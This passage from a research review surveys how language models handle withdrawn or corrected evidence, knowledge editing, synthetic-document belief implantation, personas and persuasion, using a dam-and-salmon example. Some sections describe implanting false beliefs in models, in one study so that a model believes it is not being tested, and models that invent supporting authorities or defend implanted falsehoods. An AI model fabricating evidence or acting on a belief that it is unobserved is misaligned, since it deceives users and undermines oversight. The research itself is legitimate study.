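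On the rule puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed in 47% of the cases where its answer should have stayed the same and in 60% of those with a correction. In 84% of the cases in another set, it answered correctly without the irrelevant messages but incorrectly with them. These rates are high partly because a case counted as a failure if the model failed any of three attempts. In a smaller pilot with 135 noisy examples, three larger models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%. None of the three is near the current frontier.

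Telling Qwen3.5-9B to keep track of the valid evidence made it slightly worse at the first two kinds of case. Xu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model according to how much its list of remaining rules overlapped with the correct list, and its failure rates on those cases fell to 6% and 8%. Training only on the circuit puzzles reduced them to 31% and 34%, so part of the skill carried over to a different subject.

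### Withdrawing one reason when another remains

The rights approval should stand without the consent forms, since another reason still supports it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, from November 2026, tests ten models that anyone can download on cases like this. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and all ten are far weaker than today's best models.

In each test, the model first reads some evidence and answers a question. The user then withdraws part of the evidence, without saying it was false, and asks the question again. The first exchange stays in the conversation.

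In the simplest task, the model must choose one of three candidates. It should choose the candidate with priority if there is one, and otherwise the one with the highest score. Suppose the user says that B has priority and then withdraws that statement. The model's answer should then change unless B also has the highest score.

The models answered the first question almost perfectly. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same.

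The 93.1% makes the models look better than they are. A model that crossed B off the list and chose the better of the other two would be right every time the answer should change and wrong every time it should not. OLMo-3-7B nearly did this, scoring 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should not. Some written explanations contain the same mistake. In one case, the user withdrew a sentence about a candidate with 837 points, and that candidate lost priority. Two Gemma models then excluded the candidate entirely and chose one with 774 points as the highest scorer.

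The average also hides large differences between models. When the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-32B was right 97.8% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%, and Qwen3-14B only 17.1%. Size does not fully explain these differences, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one (29.2%).

This task is closer to a moral verdict than most of the others, because a standing rule connects the facts to a choice. A model that wrongly rejects B may have misapplied the rule or lost track of the facts. A developer could find out which by stating the remaining evidence in a fresh conversation. If the model then chose B, it could apply the rule, and the earlier conversation had caused the error. If it still rejected B, the problem would be how it applied the rule.

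The researchers adapted three existing datasets for the other tasks. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and identifies where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it uses a set of premises to classify a statement as true, false or unknown. Some ProofWriter statements have two or three independent derivations, which makes them a good match for the rights approval. For example, "Anne is quiet" follows from "blue people are quiet" and "Anne is blue", and also from "kind people are quiet" and "Anne is kind".

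The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote a short explanation before its second answer.

| Task | First answer | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
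| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On bAbI, unlike on the candidate task, the models did worse when the answer should change. In the two logic tasks, the models often got the first question wrong, so the withdrawal did not cause every later error. When the answer should change in these tasks, the right new answer is always "unknown", so a model that said "unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of those cases right without reconsidering anything. This may explain some of the high FOLIO scores.

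Some models also confused contraction with revision. In one ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could not be derived, but answered "false" instead of "unknown".

### Written reasoning, instructions and training

Having the models write a short explanation raised their accuracy by 13 to 28 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. This fits the theoretical result that writing out steps lets a transformer carry out longer chains of inference. Current models usually reason at much greater length than the few sentences in this study, so they may well do better.

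Instructions helped less. The researchers gave five of the models several kinds of reminder after the withdrawal. Telling them to judge from the remaining evidence, and to keep the old answer if it still had support, raised accuracy on unchanged answers by an average of 3.2 points. Just asking them to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 examples per task improved the same five models by an average of 32 to 53 points on unchanged answers, depending on the task. All five reached about 99% on choosing a candidate. But models trained only on that task gained just 2 to 6 points on the other three, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 11 points on FOLIO. The models may have learned a pattern specific to the training task instead of a general habit of checking what support remains.

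A developer who wants a model to keep the rights approval for the right reason should therefore train and test it on moral verdicts. Examples about candidates and scores are unlikely to be enough.

### When the correction arrives

A model may treat a correction differently when it comes after the model has given a verdict than when it comes at the start. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this means a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds some causes of the failure, but the memo still sounds like a presentation to the board.

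Lin, Li and their team gave two models the same information in different orders. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and 42.8% when it came after. Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded in 55.4% and 45.7%. Traces of the old interpretation were about twice as common in code as in ordinary writing, probably because an early assumption can shape the whole structure of a program. Both models are now several generations old, and Gemini-2.5-Pro also graded the answers, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution.

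Timing affects degrees of belief too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten items, with neutral text in the other places. In four models, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, the evidence moved the stated probability further when it came first. Even a small shift like this can matter near a threshold. If the stated risk to the salmon were 0.22 with the survey first and 0.18 with it last, the stewardship verdict would reverse.

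Models may also repeat an answer after new evidence has refuted it. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) covers questions about videos in which new clues can contradict the model's previous answer. Fourteen open models repeated the refuted answer in 29.0% to 65.0% of such cases. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so in 14.7% to 29.4%. These four are among the newer models in any of the tests, though they too are now behind the frontier. They gave an answer that fitted all the clues in only 38.9% to 61.7% of cases, so even when they dropped the refuted answer, they did not always find a better one.

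One possible remedy is to remove the model's earlier answers from the conversation. For three models in the video study, this worked about as well as having the user point out each wrong answer. It may not work for every task. In the candidate task, preventing the models from attending to their first answer when they began the second improved accuracy on unchanged answers by only 0.9 points, while hiding the evidence reduced it by 12.3 points. Still, removing old verdicts is easy, and a system that derives verdicts from a shared base doesn't need them.

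### Consequences that nobody states

In the tests so far, the user usually says which piece of evidence has changed. In *STALE*, a benchmark of outdated memories (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the model has to work out the consequences itself. For example, if a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg, the assistant should stop planning bike commutes. This is update rather than revision, but the assistant still has to carry the change through to its advice.

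The best model they tested was Gemini-3.1-pro, with an overall accuracy of 55.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Both came out in early 2026, and much stronger models have followed. Gemini's results depended heavily on how the question was phrased:

| Question | The news concerns the same fact | The news affects the fact indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Asks for advice without mentioning the old fact | 71% | 55% |
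| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |

If asked directly, a model with this profile might say the salmon will die, but write a speech on request about why the dam is good for salmon. A developer who tested only the direct question would conclude that the correction had worked. The same gap appears in tests with probabilities, where larger models infer hidden quantities better but don't reliably make better predictions from them.

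Some of the indirect cases are debatable. In one, a user who was living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during very dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives there, but the user might be on holiday, and it might be better to ask. Part of the low score for indirect news may therefore reflect uncertain inferences. That would not explain the 30% for news about the same fact. Better memory can greatly help a weak model. For example, CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

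### Editing a fact in the weights

Corrections in a conversation disappear when the conversation ends. Changing the model's weights is more permanent, and the most direct way is to find and alter the part of the network that supplies a fact. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, finds the activations that most affect the model's answer, then changes the weights of one layer so that the same subject produces a different answer. For instance, an edited model might complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

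The first evaluations mainly tested whether the model gave the new answer, including to rephrased questions. Researchers then began to study what else an edit changed, or its *ripple effects*, a term with two meanings. RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether facts that follow from the edit have changed as they should. If they haven't, the model keeps conclusions that no longer have support. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for needless loss, meaning damage to facts that should have stayed the same.

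They found that even the best editing method of the time seriously affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. The damage tended to reach facts that the model represented similarly to the edited one, whether or not they were logically connected. An edit about salmon might therefore change a model's answers about trout in another river but not its answers about the local fishing lodge. A single ROME edit did little harm to other facts, but 50 did a lot, while MEMIT stayed fairly stable at 200. A town that regularly corrects its records would soon reach such numbers. Retraining the model on the facts most disturbed by an edit reduced the side effects by about 55%.

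### Edits that leave the old fact in place

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *One Mask to Rule Them All* for why edits spread so poorly. They suspected that ROME and MEMIT hide the old fact without erasing it. To test this, they looked for a small set of weights in an edited layer that would bring back the old answer when switched off. They trained one such "mask" on 3,000 edits for each method and model, then applied it to edits not used in training.

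Switching off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of these new edits. The mask had not been trained on these edits, so it could not have supplied the original answers, which must still have been somewhere in the model. Further analysis suggests that an edit produces an unusually strong signal, which later layers attend to so heavily that it overrides the old fact. When the researchers blocked the same weights before editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%.

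The three models, GPT-2 XL, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, are small by current standards. The experiment also measures whether the old answer comes back rather than whether the edit propagates, so poor propagation is an inference, though a plausible one. If "the salmon will survive" remains in the network, a question that does not trigger the edit's strong signal could still lead to the old conclusion. A stewardship question that mentions only "the river's wildlife" might do this.

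For a shared factual base, this is worse than an edit that fails outright, because the model would pass a direct test on the salmon while some verdicts still relied on a fact the developer believed had been removed.

### Training on documents about a new fact

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* is less targeted. Another language model generates thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports written as if the new fact were true, and the developer trains the model on them much as it was originally trained.

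Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and direct weight editing as ways to make Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, believe 24 false claims. The claims ranged from plausible news events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they used the most effective of 20 candidate prompts. They edited weights with AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME and MEMIT. For document training, they used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

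They then ran three groups of tests, which can be illustrated with the false claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F:

- *Generality*: does the model use the claim when it writes software for a smart oven, discusses safety in a bakery or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget?
- *Robustness*: does the model stand by the claim when a user tells it to reason from first principles, when it has to find errors in a text, or when another model argues against it for four turns?
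- *Internal representation*: do truth probes and similar tools treat the claim like something the model learned in its original training?

| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | good, except for some obvious falsehoods | poor | unlike genuine knowledge |
| Direct weight editing | poor | poor | poor |
| Synthetic documents | good, except for some obvious falsehoods | good for most claims, weaker for obvious falsehoods | like genuine knowledge, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge |

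Some of the success on generality may come from the documents. Slocum and his coauthors wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true, including background and likely consequences, and based the documents on that description. The model may therefore have read about some consequences instead of working them out.

A bare sentence such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law" leaves open what else should change, for example whether a year on Earth still has the same length. With a fuller description, the developer settles such questions in advance instead of leaving them to an entrenchment ordering. For the dam, the documents would have to state whether the survey casts doubt on the claims about the trout as well as those about the salmon. They should not state whether the dam is right, because training on them could then change the model's principles along with its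 factual beliefs.

Even successful training did not always produce one consistent belief. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. If one perspective led the model to solve problems with the law and another led it to criticize such a text, the two perspectives would no longer share the same facts.

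The robustness results also show a drawback for a factual base. In debates, the trained models often tried to convince their opponent that the false claim was true. Resistance to argument is useful when the inserted fact is right, but if the fish survey turned out to be wrong, the town would want the model to accept the correction, and a model trained to believe the survey might defend it. Withdrawing a fact would also be awkward, because all three methods insert a claim. That suits revision, but a contraction would need documents saying that nobody knows whether the salmon will survive.

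The poor robustness of prompting matters less here because Slocum and his coauthors wanted models to believe falsehoods. It is sensible for a prompted model to drop a falsehood when told to think for itself. A true correction doesn't conflict with the rest of what the model knows in the same way.

### Making a model treat prompted facts as its own

Document training requires a new run for every set of facts, which is impractical if the facts keep changing. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that believes whatever the developer writes between special markers in the prompt. They wanted to make safety tests more convincing, for example by making a model believe that nobody is testing it. They took documents about thousands of false facts, put the relevant fact in front of each document, and trained the model to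 predict the text that followed.

They tested the model on facts that it had not seen in training and measured its *belief rate*, the share of answers in which it acted as if the fact were true without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The main results are for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but two others of about the same size showed similar trends.

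When the original model went along with a fact in the prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from, and each such answer counted as a failure. Its low starting rate therefore does not show that it ignored the prompt. In advice about the dam, readers should see a phrase like "according to the new fish survey." So the original model may already do much of what a council needs, and the special training removes useful information about sources.

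The trained model gave in to a user's objections more often than a model trained on documents about that one fact, although its activations suggested stronger belief. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that finds words a model's middle layers point toward while it writes. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than usual for false facts. In the trained model, the results for a false fact between the markers were much like those for a true one. A further round of reinforcement learning reduced mentions of the prompt, but it rewarded nearly the same behavior that the belief rate measures, so Sutradhar and Roger warn that the improved scores are harder to trust.

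This design resembles a shared factual base more than the other methods do, because the facts sit in one place and the developer can correct them without retraining. But the trained model sometimes added facts of its own. In one answer, it invented authorities who supported the false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. If a town put the fish survey between the markers, such a model might support it with a second survey that never took place, and the verdicts would then rest partly on evidence nobody had entered in the base.

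## Do language models hold the same facts under every perspective?

In a shared-base design, the perspectives differ only in their values. This isn't guaranteed when a developer tells a language model to answer as a welfare economist or a river steward, because the instruction may also change which evidence the model accepts. Even if it doesn't, the verdicts may depend on things other than facts about the dam, such as the wording of the question.

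Most of the experiments on this, too, used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Personas and factual judgment

A *persona* is a character or social identity that a prompt tells a model to adopt. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, gave eight models eight personas that differed in political and demographic attributes. The models then judged whether headlines were true and interpreted numerical results from scientific research, two tasks taken from studies of people.

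Assigning personas to language models made them up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were also up to 90% more likely to interpret data about gun control correctly when the right interpretation suited the persona's politics. The 90% is a relative increase, such as from 40% to 76%. Typical effects were smaller in both cases. Prompts intended to remove the bias mostly failed.

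The gun control result is the more serious one for a shared factual base, because a model that interprets the same table differently depending on its persona has different facts under each. Given the same fish counts, it might conclude as a steward that the salmon are declining and as a supporter of the power company that they are not. If every persona made a model slightly worse at judging headlines in the same way, the perspectives could still agree with each other, though they would all be wrong slightly more often.

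Personas can reduce accuracy even on questions unrelated to politics. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reported that early models scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tests when told to answer as a physically disabled person instead of an able-bodied one. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that even expert personas lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, in every version tested, although they improved some kinds of writing.

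The political bias may depend on having a persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reran four studies on ten models without personas. The studies tested *motivated reasoning*, in which people reason toward the conclusion they want. In one of the original studies, people who read about a US energy law moved closer to their party's position if they were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. The models did not reproduce the human pattern in any of the four studies. Of the 22 correlations between human and model averages, only three were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53.

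The two findings are compatible, since a model with no assigned party has no party position to defend. But the weak correlations show only that the models' opinions did not shift the way people's did, not that the models weighed evidence fairly. Still, it seems sensible to have a model work out the facts before it receives a persona, and then include those facts in the prompt for each perspective.

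A persona's label can also affect how much a model responds to new information. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) measured the opinions of partisan personas before and after a briefing. Swapping the party label, with twelve other attributes held fixed, changed the briefing's effect by 0.38 points for personas with typically Democratic demographics and by 0.13 for those with typically Republican ones. These changes would be appropriate if the two labels stood for different values, but not if they altered what the model took the briefing to show. To tell which is happening, an experimenter would have to ask about the facts and the verdict separately.

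Personas are also poor predictors of what real people will conclude. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), none of six models reproduced the distribution of people's initial beliefs from their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. When the models had to simulate both the initial and later beliefs, their updates did not match people's either. People's actual initial beliefs were much more informative than the personas, so a town forecasting a vote should ask residents what they believe now about the salmon.

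### Playing a role without believing it

A model's answers can change without much change in what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using 15 personas whose beliefs are partly mistaken by modern standards, including ten historical figures. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the person would have believed. One of Darwin's was that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. They also collected 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected, to check that a persona did not make all falsehoods look truer.

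They created the personas in four ways:

- *Prompting* described the person's identity, era and limits of knowledge.
- *In-context examples* gave up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the name.
- *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers in character.
- *Character training* was more extensive. The researchers wrote a short statement of the person's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained it on self-descriptions in character.

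The study included *emergent misalignment* for comparison. This happens when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, here harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other areas.

The researchers measured the internal change with a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also made each model assert a false claim, then told it that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

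| Training | Probe shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting and in-context examples also changed the internal representation very little, and models given personas this way defended the claims even less often than the fine-tuned ones. The models had still adopted the personas, since the prompted model identified itself as the character every time and the fine-tuned model did so 98% of the time. When challenged, the fine-tuned model often took back a claim but kept speaking as the character.

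The last row is not fully comparable with the others because it uses different claims. Its probe shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while its other two figures cover 13 categories of statement. The probe shift for character training is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.124 as a reading from a middle layer, where the probe worked poorly on text in chat format. The corresponding figure was 0.20 at the deeper layer the researchers preferred.

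Under all four kinds of persona, the probe rated the person's false beliefs slightly higher than the matched falsehoods. The model's answers showed the same pattern. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended 14% of the person's false beliefs, 0.5% of the matched falsehoods, and 65% of the true statements that the person would have accepted.

### What this means for a later correction

A model's next word depends on both what is true and who is supposed to be speaking. Sturgeon and colleagues found one direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones, and another that separated what the person being portrayed would have believed from what they would have rejected. The two directions were almost exactly perpendicular. The network can therefore represent a statement both as false and as something Darwin would say, and a persona may just give the second representation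 more influence over the answer.

If the steward's answers about fish draw on the same representation of truth as every other perspective's, one correction about the dam should change them all. But if they draw on what the model has learned about how stewards talk, the steward may still answer that the salmon will survive, even though a probe shows that the model represents this as false. The experiments did not test corrections made after the personas were created, so they do not show which happens. A developer would have to check the steward's factual answers and verdicts as well as the probe.

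Deeper training carries a different risk, since the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after character training than before. A steward trained this way might have its own version of the facts and defend it when the fish survey contradicts it. Character training also rotated the truth direction, so a probe trained on the original model could give wrong results on the new one. Prompted perspectives are probably easier to keep consistent with shared facts, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh matched people's values best when they combined prompts with fine-tuning or steering.

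A long conversation can change how a language model represents truth, even without further training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on general yes-or-no questions and then replayed role-play conversations to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). In one conversation, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it came to describe itself as a god. After several turns, the probe rated false answers about the conversation's topic as truer than correct ones. Its ratings for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

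Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe to separate truth from expected behavior by including examples where the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, so it was not just detecting which answer the model was about to give. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story changed the reading much less.

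The difference from the Darwin experiments may be due to the length and style of the conversations, although the two teams also used different models and probes. For a pluralistic model, it is safer to run each perspective in its own conversation with the same list of facts. If a steward and an engineer debated the dam in a single conversation, the model might represent the salmon's survival as true during one speech and false during the next.

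### Do verdicts move only when relevant facts move?

Shared facts are not enough to keep value judgments consistent if a verdict can change while the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested for such changes with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to judge. The study then changed how the posts told the story or how the prompt asked for a verdict, while keeping the underlying conflict the same.

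| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A small edit, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as that the narrator's friends all agree with them | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
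| Giving only the story, with no instructions | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from a smaller sample. Each of the four models changed its verdict on between 4% and 13% of posts when rerun with nothing changed, so the small edits had no clear effect, but retelling the story did. In the last row, the models often gave practical advice and blamed nobody, which explains part of the difference.

Some of these changes are defensible. A remark about what the narrator's friends think is weak evidence about the conflict, and a retelling may remove clues about the narrator's attitude. But where the instructions appear has no bearing on who was at fault. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed, so longer reasoning did not solve the problem. If a developer corrects a fact and rewrites the prompt at the same time, either change could explain a new verdict.

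Which changes are relevant also depends on the perspective. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. They then spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family members. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a small survey, people responded most strongly to family ties (12 points), while most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

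Replacing a stranger with a family member should not change a verdict from a strictly impartial welfare perspective, but it should change one from a perspective that includes special duties to family. A model's overall sensitivity to such changes therefore cannot show whether it is making a mistake. A test using the dam case would have to specify in advance which facts matter to each perspective.

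### Opposed framings and persuasion

A model may also agree with whatever the question assumes. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia's coverage of controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. Another model then rated how closely the positions in the two answers matched, with 100 meaning complete consistency.

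Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-5 scored 26, and a model with no chatbot training scored 7. Refusals affect these scores, because refusing both prompts counts as fully consistent and refusing one counts as half consistent. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest score, 69, but refused 30% of the time. Refusals explain much less of Claude Sonnet 4's score, since it refused only 7% of the time.

A pluralistic model's job may be to present both sides, so a low score is not always a fault. It is a fault if the two answers contradict each other about a fact, for example if one says the factories raised wages and the other says they lowered them. The benchmark does not separate these cases, and the paired prompts sometimes mention different facts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training based on AGM could produce more consistent values, with entrenchment set by how much the training texts agree. They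 add that such training would require measuring contradiction and logical consequence inside a network's representations, which nobody yet has a way to do.

Continued argument can change a model's position too. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases after a debate. When the other model used only one persuasive technique, GPT-5 changed its position in 73% of cases for information, 66% for appeals to empathy and 61% for appeals to values. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position in only 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the technique.

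The appeals to empathy and values worked almost as well as information. That may be acceptable in a model that gives its own opinion, but a model answering from the stewardship perspective should keep the stewards' principles until the stewards change them. Otherwise, a persuasive user could lead the model to violate fixed principles over a long discussion without correcting any facts.

### Changing the values instead of the facts

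Some tests keep the situation fixed and change the values. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 345 high-stakes dilemmas with 11 descriptions of a character's values, which gives 3,795 perspectives. The models had to say whether the character would accept an action before and after events that might change those values. In a *half-shift*, the character first favors one value and then comes to endorse two competing values equally, so the right answer changes from "yes" or "no" to "ambiguous". In a *false shift*, something challenges the character's values but the character does not change them.

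| Model | Half-shift: before | Half-shift: after | False shift: before | False shift: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 59.9% | 81.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.6% | 51.3% | 92.2% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 93.9% | 37.4% | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.0% | 24.6% | 83.4% | 50.7% |

Across all 14 models, accuracy fell by an average of 43 percentage points in the half-shifts. Lee and colleagues conclude that models have trouble adapting to changed values. But the models also had trouble answering "ambiguous" when nothing had changed, and GPT-5 was right only 24% of the time when a character endorsed both values equally from the start. Much of the drop may therefore come from a tendency not to say that the character's values leave the question unsettled. This would be a problem for welfare after the fish survey, when the yes-or-no rules support neither approval nor opposition.

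Models were also harder to steer toward a value the more strongly they favored the opposing value by default, although the correlation was weak (−0.24). If a model is only weakly steered toward stewardship, the verdict labeled as stewardship might therefore be its default verdict.

Developers can also edit moral judgments directly. Ripa and Davies (2026) tested this in *CounterMoral* with about 1,200 edits, such as changing what "cheating on an exam" illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They mainly used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. After edits with ROME, the weight-editing method, the model almost always produced the new word in the original sentence. It did so 79% of the time when they reworded the verb, but only 27% when they reworded the action. With a small set of add-on weights instead, these rates rose to 93% and 86%.

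Given the 27%, ROME seems to have attached the new judgment more to a phrase than to the act it describes. An edit about "building the dam" might not change the model's answer to a question about "damming the river". Even a perfect edit would be the wrong response to the fish survey. It would store the verdict without the reason for it, so a later recount would not reverse the verdict.

### An experiment that crosses perspectives with facts

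Testing the five requirements directly would require pairing every perspective with every version of the facts. The table does this for the dam, using the yes-or-no rules. "None" means the rules support neither approval nor opposition, so the prompt has to offer "none" as an answer.

| What the model learns | Welfare | Stewardship | Rights | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original facts | approve | approve | approve | the model's own opinion replaces a verdict |
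| The town had the contractor's address wrong | approve | approve | approve | a verdict changes because the prompt did |
| The salmon will die | none | oppose | approve | welfare opposes |
| The salmon study was worthless | none | none | approve | stewardship opposes |
| Household bills will not fall | none | approve | approve | welfare opposes |
| The consent forms are missing | approve | approve | approve, on public ownership alone | the rights approval lapses |
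| The consent forms and the proof of public ownership are both missing | approve | approve | none | rights opposes |
| The salmon will die, but a recount then shows they will survive | approve | approve | approve | stewardship still opposes |

The likely mistakes are predictions based on how the models behave. The models are reluctant to answer "ambiguous", often treat withdrawn evidence as false, and tend to drop a conclusion even when another reason still supports it.

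The overall score would be misleading, because a model that approved of the dam every time would be right in 18 of the 24 cells, or 75%. The experimenter should therefore report the six cells where the verdict should change separately from the others, and add a second proposal that most perspectives oppose at the start.

Verdicts alone do not test all five requirements. The experimenter should also ask the factual questions in every cell, and the answers should match across each row. After each correction, the model should still approve if asked to suppose the original facts were true. Half the runs should give the perspective before the correction and half after it. The model should state its reason each time, so that an approval based on the missing consent forms does not count as correct.

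Experiments on this question need to control for wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used two models to write versions of the same complaints in 36 guises. Persona effects that appeared in both models' versions explained about 1.6% of the variation in the estimated probability of a monetary remedy, while consistent differences between the two writers explained 47%. With only one set of prompts, a researcher could easily mistake the writer's style for an effect of the persona. Each cell therefore needs several wordings, preferably from different writers, and repeated runs to measure how often the model changes its verdict by chance.

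The experimenter would also have to decide whether to state each perspective's rules or only name the perspective. Stating the rules makes the correct answers clear. Giving only a name, such as "river steward", is closer to how people use these models, but the model may then apply principles that nobody has written down. With only a name, the experimenter can judge each cell against the model's verdict in a fresh conversation that lists all the facts.

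A limited search found no study that has run this full experiment. *Before You Poll with LLMs* comes closest because it combines personas with new information, but it does not include surviving alternative reasons or irrelevant corrections. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) crosses the model's persona with the user's identity and opinion, but does not change the facts. The full experiment would not be large. With two orders, five wordings and ten runs for each of the 24 cells, it would take 2,400 conversations per model. By comparison, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected more than 129,000 judgments from four models.
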